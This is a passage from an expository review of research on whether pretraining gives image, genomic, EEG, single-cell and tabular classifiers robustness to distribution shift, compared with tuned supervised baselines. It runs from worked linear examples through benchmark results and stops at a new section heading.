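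A model that starts at $(0, 2)$ ends at $(1.10, 2)$, and one that starts at $(0, -2)$ ends at $(1.10, -2)$. Both give $(1, 0)$ a score of 1.10, and they agree on every other input of the kind they were trained on. On the new input $(1, 1)$, the first model's score is 3.10, which gives the positive class a probability of 96%, and the second model's score is −0.90, which gives it 29%. If the second feature stands for darkness, its ideal starting weight is probably close to zero, so that an animal gets the same score by day and by night. Pretraining on photographs taken at all hours might produce such a weight, while a random start would have one only by luck.

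Pretraining has no such influence when the labelled data already contain every combination of features. Suppose the first feature is an animal's shape and the second is the setting, with $+1$ for a cat's shape or an indoor setting and $-1$ for a dog's shape or an outdoor setting. As before, the setting matches the animal in 90% of the reference photographs. Suppose also, for illustration, that the classes are equally common and that the shape, as the classifier measures it, is right 80% of the time, independently of the setting. All four combinations occur, so $W$ is the whole plane and training retains no part of the initial weights.

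Training then gives shape a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ and setting a weight of $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.20$. A cat-shaped animal outdoors scores $1.39 - 2.20 = -0.81$, so the classifier calls it a dog. Because the classifier follows the setting whenever the two cues disagree, it is right 90% of the time on the reference data but 10% of the time if the link between animal and setting reverses. Using shape alone would give 80% in both cases. A pretrained model that began with all its weight on shape would still rely mainly on the setting after training.

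The theorem covers a linear classifier with fixed features, trained until it converges. Fine-tuning a neural network also changes the features, can end at many different solutions and usually stops before it converges, so pretraining could affect how the network handles even familiar inputs. For instance, if a pretrained encoder had discarded colour, a linear probe on its outputs couldn't use a misleading colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore use the theorem for intuition and run experiments to test whether the same pattern holds for large networks.

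### Testing the rule on ImageNet

The experiments compare in-support shifts, where every input could reasonably have come from the reference distribution, even if rarely, with out-of-support shifts, where some inputs could not have. Changes in class frequencies or spurious correlations are usually in-support, while a move to a new kind of image or place is usually out-of-support. There are exceptions, such as when a subpopulation is absent from the reference data.

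Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 55 pretrained models, fine-tuned on ImageNet, against 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNet-V2. The largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, so more scale seems unlikely to solve the difficulty of ImageNet-V2.

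However, sketches and repeated photographs differ in many ways, so the researchers also made four shifts by altering ImageNet. They tinted images by mixing each pixel with a single colour, weighted at 25%.

| Shift | Reference images | Shifted images | Type | Effective robustness of pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious tint | Half have their class's own tint, half a random tint | All have a random tint | In-support | Close to zero |
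| Label shift | 500 classes are rarer than the other 500 | The rarer classes become the more common ones | In-support | Close to zero |
| Unseen tint | No tint | All have a random tint | Out-of-support | Substantial |
| Flip | Upright | Flipped vertically | Out-of-support | Substantial |

They fine-tuned CLIP and AugReg in several ways, including fitting a linear probe first or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier. None of these variations gave a useful amount of effective robustness on the in-support shifts.

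The two tint shifts make the best comparison because the test images have the same kind of tint and only the labelled reference images differ. The same pretrained models performed well when the tints were new to the classifier, but not when the tints had been a useful clue during fine-tuning. The pretraining data was the same in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain by its contents alone, as the second view tries to do.

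To save computation, the researchers drew the baseline trend from only one network, a vision transformer trained from scratch, at successive stages of training. Neither pretrained model had learned from images alone, so the result is indirect evidence about unlabelled pretraining. The result also depends on thorough fine-tuning. When the researchers started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier and fine-tuned it with a very low learning rate or for very few passes through the data, it kept substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint. But its accuracy was generally lower on both the reference and the shifted images, so few people would choose those settings.

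### Dividing natural test sets

Natural shifts usually mix the two kinds. A few of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch look almost like photographs, for example, and could pass for ImageNet images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues separated such images from the rest by training a second classifier to tell reference images from shifted ones. If $p(\text{ref} \mid x)$ is its estimate of the probability that image $x$ came from the reference set, Bayes' rule gives

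$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{shift}}(x)} = \frac{p(\text{ref} \mid x)}{p(\text{shift} \mid x)} \cdot \frac{p(\text{shift})}{p(\text{ref})}.$$

They called an image in-support if this ratio was at least 0.2. For ImageNet-Sketch, they combined 100,000 ImageNet images with about 51,000 sketches, so the last fraction is about 0.51. A sketch therefore counted as in-support if the classifier gave it at least a 28% chance of coming from ImageNet.

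| Test set | In-support images | Out-of-support images |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,920 | 8,080 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 162 | 50,727 |
| ImageNet-R | 588 | 29,412 |

On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pretrained models had much higher average effective robustness on the out-of-support images than on the in-support ones. The out-of-support images were also harder, which left more room for improvement. To allow for this, the researchers measured each image's difficulty by how many baseline models got it wrong, then reweighted the out-of-support images to match the difficulty of the in-support ones. The gap shrank but remained large.

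Only 162 sketches were in-support, so chance could easily shift one model's accuracy by about 4 points. Testing the pretrained and baseline models on the same images cancels part of that error, but the estimate for ImageNet-Sketch is still rough. The larger in-support part of ImageNet-R makes the general pattern more convincing. The researchers also tried to divide ObjectNet, but fewer than 50 of its images counted as in-support, too few for a reliable accuracy estimate.

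ImageNet-V2 fits the rule less well. Most of its images counted as out-of-support, yet pretraining barely helped with these or the rest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 looks so much like ImageNet that extrapolation isn't the problem, and that its images may just be harder. That is plausible, but it means that a detectable difference from the reference data is not enough to predict a benefit from pretraining, because a classifier trained to tell two sets apart can use any difference between them, including ones irrelevant to recognising the objects.

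### Correcting the labelled data

If pretraining and bias correction address separate problems, combining them should help more than either does alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on FMoW, a dataset of satellite images. They fine-tuned a CLIP model to help with images from later years, and used Deep Feature Reweighting to help with regions that had few training images. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer of a network, on data weighted so that every group has the same total weight.

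Each method gave some effective robustness in the worst region, and combining them gave the most. Over 64 training runs, the two methods mostly corrected different images, and using both corrected most of the images that either one had corrected alone. This is more direct evidence than the total score that the methods deal with different failures, because methods that solved the same problem would have corrected many of the same images.

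A similar test on CIFAR-10 combined a spurious tint with a black border around the shifted images. Here pretraining and correction overlapped more, probably because every test image had both problems. Using pretraining and correction together gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness.

The more surprising experiment used very little labelled data. In CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A classifier trained on it to recognise blond hair can use gender as a shortcut, and will then do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning CLIP on all of CelebA gave it very little effective robustness on whichever of the four combinations of gender and hair colour it classified least accurately.

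The researchers then made a small dataset without the shortcut. They used an image editor to make a second version of each photograph of a woman with the opposite hair colour, and kept only the changes inside the outline of the hair. Age, face and hairstyle therefore could not be used to predict the label. CLIP fine-tuned on just 64 of these images reached high accuracy and high effective robustness, even though the dataset contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on the edited images also avoided the shortcut, but they needed many more images to approach the same accuracy, and their accuracy carried over less well from women to men.

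This suggests that a small, carefully balanced dataset can be better for fine-tuning than a large biased one, as long as pretraining supplies the variety. The method needs few labels, but somebody has to identify the shortcut before removing it. The researchers also chose their training settings by averaging results over 32 such datasets, which a developer with only 64 images couldn't do. CLIP started as a zero-shot classifier with the class names "blond" and "non-blond", so some of its accuracy may have come from those names. A simpler dataset of 64 women, with equal numbers of each hair colour but no edited images, also worked, but less well.

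### Backgrounds in CLIP-type models

In the theorem, the bias comes from the labelled data. A zero-shot classifier can still rely on spurious features learned from its pretraining data, as results on the Waterbirds test set show. The test set pastes the same cut-out birds onto pictures of water or land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Because the same birds appear on both backgrounds, the difference must come from the backgrounds or from how well the birds blend into them.

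Wang, Lin and colleagues introduced CounterAnimal in 2024 to test CLIP's reliance on backgrounds in ordinary photographs, where an animal is harder to separate from its background. The images come from the nature site iNaturalist and cover 45 animal classes from ImageNet. Each class has a common set, such as polar bears on snow, and a counter set with a less usual background, such as polar bears on dirt. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues found that a large CLIP model was 15.0 points less accurate on the counter set than on the common set. AlphaCLIP, a version that can also take an outline of the object as input, fell by 17.0 points, from 79.0% to 62.0%.

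Rubinstein and colleagues then checked whether the backgrounds caused the gap. They used a segmentation model, which finds the outline of each object, to cut out the animal, then replaced everything else with grey and enlarged the result to fill the image. The gap was still 8.5 points. With AlphaCLIP, which received the animal's outline but could still process the background, the gap only fell to 15.2 points. They conclude that the counter images are also harder for other reasons, and that backgrounds may not be the main one.

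The researchers obtained the 8.5-point figure by using the correct label to choose among the possible outlines, and nobody has that label in practice. This matters little here, because a method without labels left a similar gap of 8.8 points. The enlargement matters more, because it also makes small animals easier to recognise. Some of the 6.5 points removed by the grey background could therefore come from the enlargement, so that figure may overstate the role of the background.

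Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by examining individual errors. They grouped the patches of an image into regions with similar representations, hid one region at a time from a CLIP model and measured how much the image's match with the predicted class name fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly in the background.

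The model misclassified 32.1% of the common images and 46.6% of the counter images, a gap of 14.5 points. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the common set and 7.26% in the counter set. These errors affected about 2.0% of the common images and 3.4% of the counter images, so they account for only about 1.4 points of the gap. In most errors across the two sets, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

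This method probably understates the effect of backgrounds. A background can make a model choose the wrong one of two similar cats even when most of the evidence comes from the animal, and the method would count that error as confusion between similar classes. More importantly, a familiar background can produce correct answers, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a bird, from the surrounding water in an example from Agarwal and colleagues. Such answers raise accuracy on the common set and widen the gap, but a count of errors leaves them out. Given the two critiques, backgrounds seem to cause some of the drop on CounterAnimal, perhaps well under half.

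Agarwal and colleagues built their own test set, COVAR, to control more of these factors. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, then varied its size, viewpoint and position. A CLIP model was 23.8 points less accurate on the images with new backgrounds than on the originals, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some classes to more than 50 points in others. Flaws introduced by the editor could explain part of the drop, but the share of errors driven by the background was also higher than on CounterAnimal, at 15.6% compared with 6.7%.

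Results from eighteen CLIP-type models gave no sign that scale alone solves the problem. ViT-bigG, the largest of those pretrained on LAION, correctly classified 61.6% of the images with new backgrounds but only 33.5% of those in which the object's size had also changed, and 32.7% of its errors on the latter were background-driven. Agarwal and colleagues recommend selecting pretraining data more carefully, arguing that models trained on a filtered collection called DataComp-1B relied less on backgrounds. Their results support this only weakly. On the images with new backgrounds, background-driven errors were slightly less common for two DataComp models than for OpenAI's models of the same design (14.2% against 15.6%, and 15.7% against 17.1%), but much more common for a DataComp model of a third design (23.6% against 14.0%).

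Training on captions does not always make a model depend less on backgrounds than training on labels does. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* illustrates this with loggerhead turtles.

In a 2022 paper, researchers added random noise to the background of photographs that four models usually classified correctly. CLIP's accuracy fell by 53.8 percentage points, from 84.6%. A supervised vision transformer of the same design lost 30.8 points, from 76.9%, and a supervised ResNet-50 lost 73.8 points, from 96.9%. These results cover only one class and a few dozen photographs, so they show only that the models' ranking can vary.

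### Cues from labels and cues from captions

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP lost most of its robustness gain when they fitted a linear classifier to ImageNet's labels. Spurious cues may be part of the reason. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show the spurious cues that usually accompany that class. It then compares 89 models, using the images with the strongest cues as the reference set and those with the weakest as the shifted set. CLIP's effective robustness on this measure also fell significantly when the researchers trained a linear classifier on its unchanged image encoder.

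This fits the third view well. The encoder was the same before and after, so the loss must have come from fitting the labels. The models also tended to depend on spurious cues in the same classes (the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.69), which is expected if many of the biases come from shared data.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, compared the two kinds of classifier more closely. They broke CLIP's image representations down into thousands of components, many of which respond to a recognisable feature, such as a watermark or a car logo. They then looked for images that CLIP confidently matched to the wrong class name, and for components that contributed far more to the match than they did for real members of the class. After checking these by hand, they had more than 220 failures of four types:

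- 76 came from words with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine;
- 78 came from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat";
- 21 came from text in the image;
- 57 came from spurious visual features.

The researchers measured how well each classifier separated real members of a class from the misleading images. Classifying by text was more robust to the spurious features than training a linear classifier on the same image representations, but it did significantly worse on ambiguous names and on text in images. Larger CLIP models did better, and more detailed class descriptions helped, especially with text in images.

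This comparison is affected by how Dreyer and colleagues collected the cases. They found the ambiguous names by searching for failures of text-based classification, and a linear classifier doesn't use names. The spurious features included 50 that earlier researchers had identified in ImageNet, which are the sort of features a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels would learn. The results are therefore good evidence that the two kinds of classifier fail in different ways, but not of which fails more often in normal use.

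In a medical example from the same study, Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell melanoma from other skin lesions, using the outputs of WhyLesion-CLIP, an image-text model for skin images. The classifier learned a shortcut from the labels, treating a red hue as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

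They then retrained the classifier, adding random variation to the representations in the direction corresponding to redness, so that redness was no longer a reliable clue. Accuracy on melanomas now fell by about 5 points instead of 21. As with the hair-colour dataset, the pretrained encoder stayed useful once somebody had found the shortcut and corrected for it.

### Deciding what counts as in-support

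The rule is useful in advance only if a developer can tell which kind of shift to expect, and the boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the spurious-tint experiment with biases of different strengths. Pretraining still gave almost no effective robustness in most cases, but it gave more when 90% of the reference images had their class's own tint. The other 10% had random tints, so the shift was in-support by definition, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it as close to out-of-support. They suggest that pretrained models learn more from the few exceptions.

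The earlier linear classifier, with one feature for shape and one for setting, helps to explain this. If every cat-shaped animal is indoors and every dog-shaped one outdoors, the reference inputs are all at $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. If three-quarters of the labels at each point match the shape, the reference data contribute weights of about $(0.55, 0.55)$ and can't determine which feature the classifier should rely on.

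A model that starts with weights of $(2, 0)$, favouring shape, ends at $(1.55, -0.45)$ and gives a cat outdoors, at $(1, -1)$, a score of 2.0. One that starts at $(0, 2)$, favouring the setting, gives it −2.0. So when the bias is complete, pretraining determines the outcome. If the data contain some exceptions, the labels eventually determine it instead. Only the exceptions push the weights in the relevant direction, so if they are rare, the change is slow, and a short period of fine-tuning may leave much of the effect of pretraining in place.

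It is therefore better to treat support as a matter of degree, which makes the rule harder to test. If pretraining helps with a shift, someone can always say that the shift required extrapolation, and if it doesn't, they can blame bias or difficulty. The synthetic experiments avoid this problem because the researchers built each shift to be of one kind. For a natural shift, a developer could follow their method and train a classifier to separate reference data from shifted data, which requires examples of the shifted data but no task labels. Even then, the 0.2 threshold is a choice, and ImageNet-V2 shows that pretraining may not help with the images classed as out of support.

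Pretraining can also do harm when a shift is clearly out-of-support. In the first worked example, the theorem implies that fine-tuning preserves the starting weight whether it is 2 or −2, regardless of which is right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Salman and colleagues, who pretrained a model on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has none. The model was highly sensitive to tennis balls in its images, while a network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not. If tennis balls started to appear in the photographs, the pretrained model would be less robust.

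## The view that narrower supervised models are often enough

The fourth view is that a carefully designed and tuned model trained only on a task's own labels often does as well as a pretrained one. The supervised networks that did well on the ImageNet shifts support this only weakly, because their training was broad. Better evidence comes from genomics, satellite imaging, brain recordings, single-cell biology and tabular data, where researchers have compared foundation models with models trained only on the task's data.

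### Tuned networks in genomics and satellite imaging

Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) made one of the broadest comparisons in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, covering about thirty foundation models and more than fifty tasks in genomics, satellite imaging and time series. They had noticed that many developers compared new foundation models only with other foundation models, so they built DASHA, an automatic procedure that imitates how a specialist would develop a supervised network for a new kind of data.

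DASHA starts from an ordinary convolutional network, which slides small filters along the input. Each filter combines $k$ positions (the kernel size) spaced $d$ apart (the dilation rate), so it spans $(k-1)d + 1$ positions. On a DNA sequence, a filter with $k = 3$ and $d = 1$ spans three neighbouring letters, while one with $k = 7$ and $d = 5$ spans 31. Settings that work well for photographs may work poorly for DNA, because the letters that matter can be far apart.

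The procedure searches for a good kernel size and dilation rate for every layer. Training a separate network for each combination would take too long, so the candidates share weights during the search. A second search chooses the training settings. In genomics, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on two starting networks, kept whichever did better on validation data and trained it on the task. They used only data from the task at every stage.

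The genomics tasks were eighteen classification problems, such as predicting whether the histones, the proteins that DNA winds around, carry a certain chemical modification at a given stretch of DNA. DASHA had an average score of 0.761, compared with 0.725 for Caduceus-PH, the best of ten foundation models. DASHA's networks had at most 10.5 million parameters, while a model with 2.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 174 billion DNA letters, scored 0.697. But much of DASHA's lead in average score came from the histone tasks. Its average rank across all eighteen tasks was 3.69, barely better than the 3.81 of the closest foundation model, so the safer conclusion is that the supervised networks only matched the foundation models.

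On nine satellite tasks, DASHA, a supervised method that uses no pretraining data, averaged 77.9%. It beat eight of the eleven pretrained models and came about one point behind the best, DOFA-Large, at 78.8%. An ordinary wide ResNet averaged 74.0%, less than any of the pretrained models. Using that ResNet as the only baseline would make pretraining appear to add nearly five points, but careful design can provide most of that gain without pretraining. In forecasting, which isn't classification, a tuned linear model with 513 parameters matched or beat most of the foundation models.

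### What ordinary held-out data leave open

Xu and colleagues mostly tested on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Their results show that pretraining added little accuracy on the reference distribution, but it may still have added robustness. Two classifiers can have the same reference accuracy and very different accuracy on shifted data, as zero-shot CLIP and ResNet-101 did on the ImageNet shifts.

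Models that perform equally well on ordinary data may not do so when the data change. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, ranked models on two datasets whose rows come in groups, once with a random split and once with whole groups kept out of training. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.49 on one dataset and 0.60 on the other, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the rankings of pretrained satellite encoders also changed substantially under most of the simulated atmospheric and sensor problems. The fourth view therefore needs evidence from tests under shift that include good supervised baselines.

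### Crop maps for new countries and years

Butsko, Van Tricht and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Geospatial Foundation Models in the Real World*, ran such a test for WorldCereal, a crop-mapping service funded by the European Space Agency. Their foundation model, Presto, is a small network pretrained on satellite and weather records sampled from around the world. They fine-tuned it to distinguish cropland from other land and, separately, to tell eight crop types apart.

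One baseline was WorldCereal's existing classifier, a set of CatBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, trained separately for each continent on features designed by experts. Another was CatBoost trained on the raw records. Butsko and colleagues also trained Presto's network from random weights to isolate the effect of pretraining. They tested each model on a random sample, on countries left out of the labelled data and on a left-out year. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Crop-type scores are averages over the types.

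| Task | Model | Random sample | New countries | New year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | CatBoost, expert features | 0.856 | 0.810 | 0.830 |
| Cropland | CatBoost, raw records | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Cropland | Presto's network, not pretrained | 0.810 | 0.705 | 0.806 |
| Cropland | Presto, pretrained | 0.861 | 0.829 | 0.886 |
| Crop type | CatBoost, raw records | 0.728 | 0.563 | 0.649 |
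| Crop type | Presto's network, not pretrained | 0.782 | 0.620 | 0.646 |
| Crop type | Presto, pretrained | 0.809 | 0.650 | 0.686 |

On cropland, the pretrained model beat the existing classifier by only 0.005 on the random sample but by 0.019 in new countries. An ordinary held-out test would not have shown most of this benefit. Pretraining also reduced the network's loss in new countries from 0.105 to 0.032, which is good evidence that it made the network more robust.

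In the crop-type results, by contrast, pretraining raised the network's score by similar amounts on the random sample (0.027) and in new countries (0.030). All three models scored about 0.16 lower in new countries than on the random sample, so pretraining improved the classifier without making it noticeably less sensitive to the change of country.

These results count against the fourth view, but they don't settle the question even for satellite data. Presto's network without pretraining is a poor baseline for cropland, since both CatBoost models beat it on every split, and nobody tested a network tuned as Xu and colleagues recommend. The new countries were absent only from the labelled training data. Presto's pretraining sample was global, so it probably included unlabelled records from them, as proponents of the second view would emphasise. Gabriel Tseng, who led Presto's development, is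 one of the study's authors.

Of the two CatBoost baselines, the one with expert features did better in new countries and the one with raw records did better in a new year. A developer choosing between them would have needed to know which change to expect, whereas pretrained Presto did best in both cases.

### Brain recordings from new people

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The signals vary a lot between people, so researchers often test generalisation by training a classifier on some people and using it on others. Foundation models have done well in these tests.

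*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 foundation models with 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks, including recognising sleep stages, emotions and imagined movements. Many of the baselines were designed for one kind of task, such as sleep staging. It excluded results where a model's pretraining data overlapped with the test dataset. The foundation models ranked higher on average than the supervised models, both on people who had contributed training data and on new people.

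Foundation models also had an advantage on new people in other benchmarks. In *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025), fine-tuned foundation models beat networks trained from scratch on most datasets. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), seven of ten foundation models ranked above EEGConformer, a supervised network for EEG, after full fine-tuning, but only five did with a linear probe. The advantage therefore depends partly on how developers adapt the model.

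A model may rank higher on new people simply because it is a better classifier overall. An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps to distinguish this from better generalisation. They pretrained one network, REVE-base, on different amounts of data, from 600 to 30,000 hours of recordings, and kept everything else the same. After fine-tuning, the extra data raised average performance by 6.69 points on familiar people and by 4.22 points on new ones, so the gap between the two groups widened. This result fits better with pretraining moving the classifier along the line than lifting it above the line, although Chen and colleagues didn't measure effective robustness.

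Performance had no consistent relation to the number of parameters across models, and REVE-base did better than the larger version of REVE. The models also differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

### Cells from new species

Single-cell sequencing measures how active each gene is in an individual cell by counting the gene's RNA molecules. A common task is to classify the cell's type from these counts. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) asked whether this requires a foundation model. Their tests included classifying cells from one species using labelled cells from another.

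For that task they used scTOP, a method they had published earlier. It ranks a cell's $G$ genes from least to most active and gives the gene with rank $R_j$ the value

$$S_j = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{R_j}{G+1}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function used earlier for accuracy on the line. Only the order of the genes matters. If one laboratory's equipment detects half as much RNA from every gene, the values should stay roughly the same. The method thus removes one common difference between experiments before any learning takes place, much as training on artificially varied stains does for tissue slides.

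scTOP then averages the labelled cells of each type into a profile and measures the new cell's similarity to every profile. Similar cell types have overlapping profiles, so it multiplies the similarities by the inverse of the matrix of overlaps. Suppose that two profiles of length 1 have an overlap of 0.8, and that a cell's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.8. The corrected scores are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 \\ 0.22 \end{pmatrix}.$$

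Most of the cell's similarity to the second type came from what the two types have in common, and the correction takes this away.

Souza and Mehta compared their methods with several pretrained models, including TranscriptFormer and Geneformer, on the same data splits. Their simple methods matched or came close to the best results on several benchmarks, and outperformed the foundation models on new cell types and on organisms absent from the training data. This is the strongest support for the fourth view under a real shift. However, the pretrained models' weights stayed fixed, so fine-tuning might have changed the result. The comparison between species also paired different classifiers with different inputs, using scTOP's scores for one and logistic regression for the other, so part of the difference may come from the classifier rather than the representation.

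*A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen foundation models against principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises the most variable genes in fifty numbers. Six of the datasets came out after October 2025, too late for any of the models to have trained on them. With the models' weights fixed, PCA ranked second overall at grouping cells of the same type. After full supervised training, the PCA-based classifier reached about 98% accuracy and again ranked second.

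They also tested the models on data measured directly in slices of tissue, which differ greatly from the separated-cell data used in pretraining. With fixed weights, none of the foundation models beat PCA at grouping these cells and tissue regions. This tests a mismatch with the pretraining data rather than a shift after classifier training, but the result fits the second view's prediction that the benefit of pretraining fades outside familiar domains. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*, had reported problems with using such models without further training.

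### Tables under shift

Foundation models for tables learn differently from the models discussed so far. Developers usually generate millions of artificial tables from random causal models that link the columns, then train a network to predict some rows' labels from the other, labelled rows. This pretraining uses labels, so results on such models are only indirect evidence about pretraining on unlabelled data.

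The best-known family is TabPFN. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper for statisticians, describes its predictions as approximate Bayesian inference. Given the user's labelled rows $D$ and a new row $x$, the network approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi,$$

an average over the possible rules $\phi$ that could have produced the table, weighted by how well each fits $D$. If the new rows are merely unusual, a good range of rules may still give sensible answers. If the rule itself has changed since $D$ was collected, more rows of $D$ only make the model more certain of the old one.

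Loza and colleagues tested these models under natural shifts in a study published in July 2026. Besides the drops of up to 0.060 in ROC-AUC mentioned earlier, they found that models with higher reference scores tended to have higher scores after the shift, and that no model was consistently above this trend. They state that every model got worse after the shift, but they also mention some slightly negative gaps, which would be improvements.

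The study concludes that pretraining on real tables gives higher scores but no extra robustness. This is hard to judge because it counts TabFM among the models pretrained on real data but describes TabFM's training tables as artificial. The study is also little help in choosing between pretrained and narrower models because it included no tree-based baseline. Tree ensembles are the standard supervised method for tables, and a drop of 0.06 could be smaller or larger than theirs.

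*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) made that comparison a year earlier on nine datasets, some of them from TableShift. XGBoost, a tree ensemble trained only on the task's labelled data, was more accurate than TabPFN v2 under both covariate shift and concept shift. Its lead was smaller under covariate shift, as one would expect from the Bayesian account.

Some results favour TabPFN. The statisticians' paper found that it sometimes beats methods designed for covariate shift. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN had the higher average score on the original data (0.854 against 0.828) and under all eight disturbances, but its score fell slightly more than XGBoost's under the most damaging one (0.098 against 0.091). The disturbances were artificial, unlike the shifts in TableShift.

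*Beyond IID* (June 2026) has the baselines that Loza and colleagues lacked. It compared three tabular foundation models with eight other methods, including tree ensembles and neural networks. For each dataset, the researchers held out random rows, later rows or whole groups, such as the rows from one hospital or country, depending on how people would use the data. Foundation models were clearly better than the rest on half of the datasets, and at least tied for best on another fifth.

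The pretrained models did worst on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on unseen groups. They also lagged on later rows, mostly because the tables used for that test tended to be large. Once the researchers accounted for size and other properties, the disadvantage on later rows was no longer significant, but the one on unseen groups remained. Several of the researchers help develop TabPFN or a competing model, TabICL, so they had no obvious reason to understate what such models can do.

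The result for unseen groups has some weaknesses. The benchmark uses different datasets for grouped and random splits, so it doesn't measure how much any one classifier's performance drops on new groups. One step in preparing the grouped data also put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage, and the model improved substantially when the researchers left that step out. They tuned each supervised model over 25 configurations but did not fine-tune the foundation models.

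### Few labels, poor tuning and newer models

Xu and colleagues found that their supervised networks still did well when trained on only 20% of the training data, losing to two foundation models in genomics and one in satellite imaging. They cut the data because defenders of foundation models often argue that tests with plenty of labels miss the main benefit of pretraining.

The advantage can be larger when labels are extremely scarce. Hou and colleagues tested classifiers on telling five cell types apart using one labelled cell of each. A baseline that used raw gene activity was right 54% of the time, and most foundation models did substantially better on one example dataset. With five labelled cells of each type, the baseline reached 88%, and only five of the thirteen foundation models consistently beat it across the datasets. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore disappeared after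 about twenty extra labels.

In astronomy, the benefit lasted longer. Buatthaisong, Slijepcevic and colleagues (2025), in *Radio Galaxy Zoo*, used a model pretrained on unlabelled images from a radio survey and fine-tuned on 729 labelled galaxies. It had an error of 1.92% in sorting galaxies into two shapes, and they report that it had beaten supervised baselines. The choice of pretraining images affected the model's confidence but didn't appear to cause systematic bias. They warn that the choice of labelled images could still cause such bias, which fits the third view.

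Contrary to the reply, pretraining on brain recordings helped more when more labels were available. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned ten pretrained networks and trained the same ten from random weights. Pretraining improved the average score by only 0.4% when they used 2% of the labelled data, but by 8.2% when they used all of it. They suggest that a pretrained network needs enough labels to adapt its representation to the task. The single-cell results may differ because Hou and colleagues left the weights fixed and assigned each cell to the type whose labelled examples were closest. When labels are few, it may therefore be better to use a pretrained representation as it is than to fine-tune all of its weights.

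Critics can also say that the foundation models were badly tuned. This is somewhat plausible for the satellite result, because Xu and colleagues fine-tuned those models themselves and, despite some extra tuning, systematically got lower scores than the developers had published. DOFA's true lead may therefore be more than one point. The objection is weaker for genomics, where Xu and colleagues used published scores.

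Poor tuning of supervised models can also make a foundation model look better than it is. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) describes a comparison of tuned foundation and supervised models on four EEG datasets. Tuning often improved the supervised models substantially, and on the smaller datasets they matched or sometimes beat the leading foundation models. On the two large clinical datasets, the leading foundation models were clearly better. For EEG, these results count against the view that narrower supervised models are often enough, but less clearly where labelled data are scarcer.

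Newer models might overturn older negative results, as the large EEG benchmark partly does, but there is less sign of this for tables. In *Beyond IID*, the newer TabPFN-3 still fell far behind supervised models on tables with more than 100,000 rows. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (October 2026) compares TabPFN-3.5 with an earlier TabPFN on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. When the labelled rows came from one state and the test rows from another, the newer model scored 78.3 on average and the older one 78.2. In the worst group, they scored 64.3 and 64.2.

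Adapting the older model with a method aimed at its weak groups raised the average worst-group score to 68.3, a larger gain than upgrading the model gave. The score rose by 8 to 10 points for two pairs of states but fell by about 5 for the move from Massachusetts to Michigan. A second version of the method raised the average to 76.9 and improved the worst-group score in all three pairs.

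## Whether fine-tuning preserves robustness

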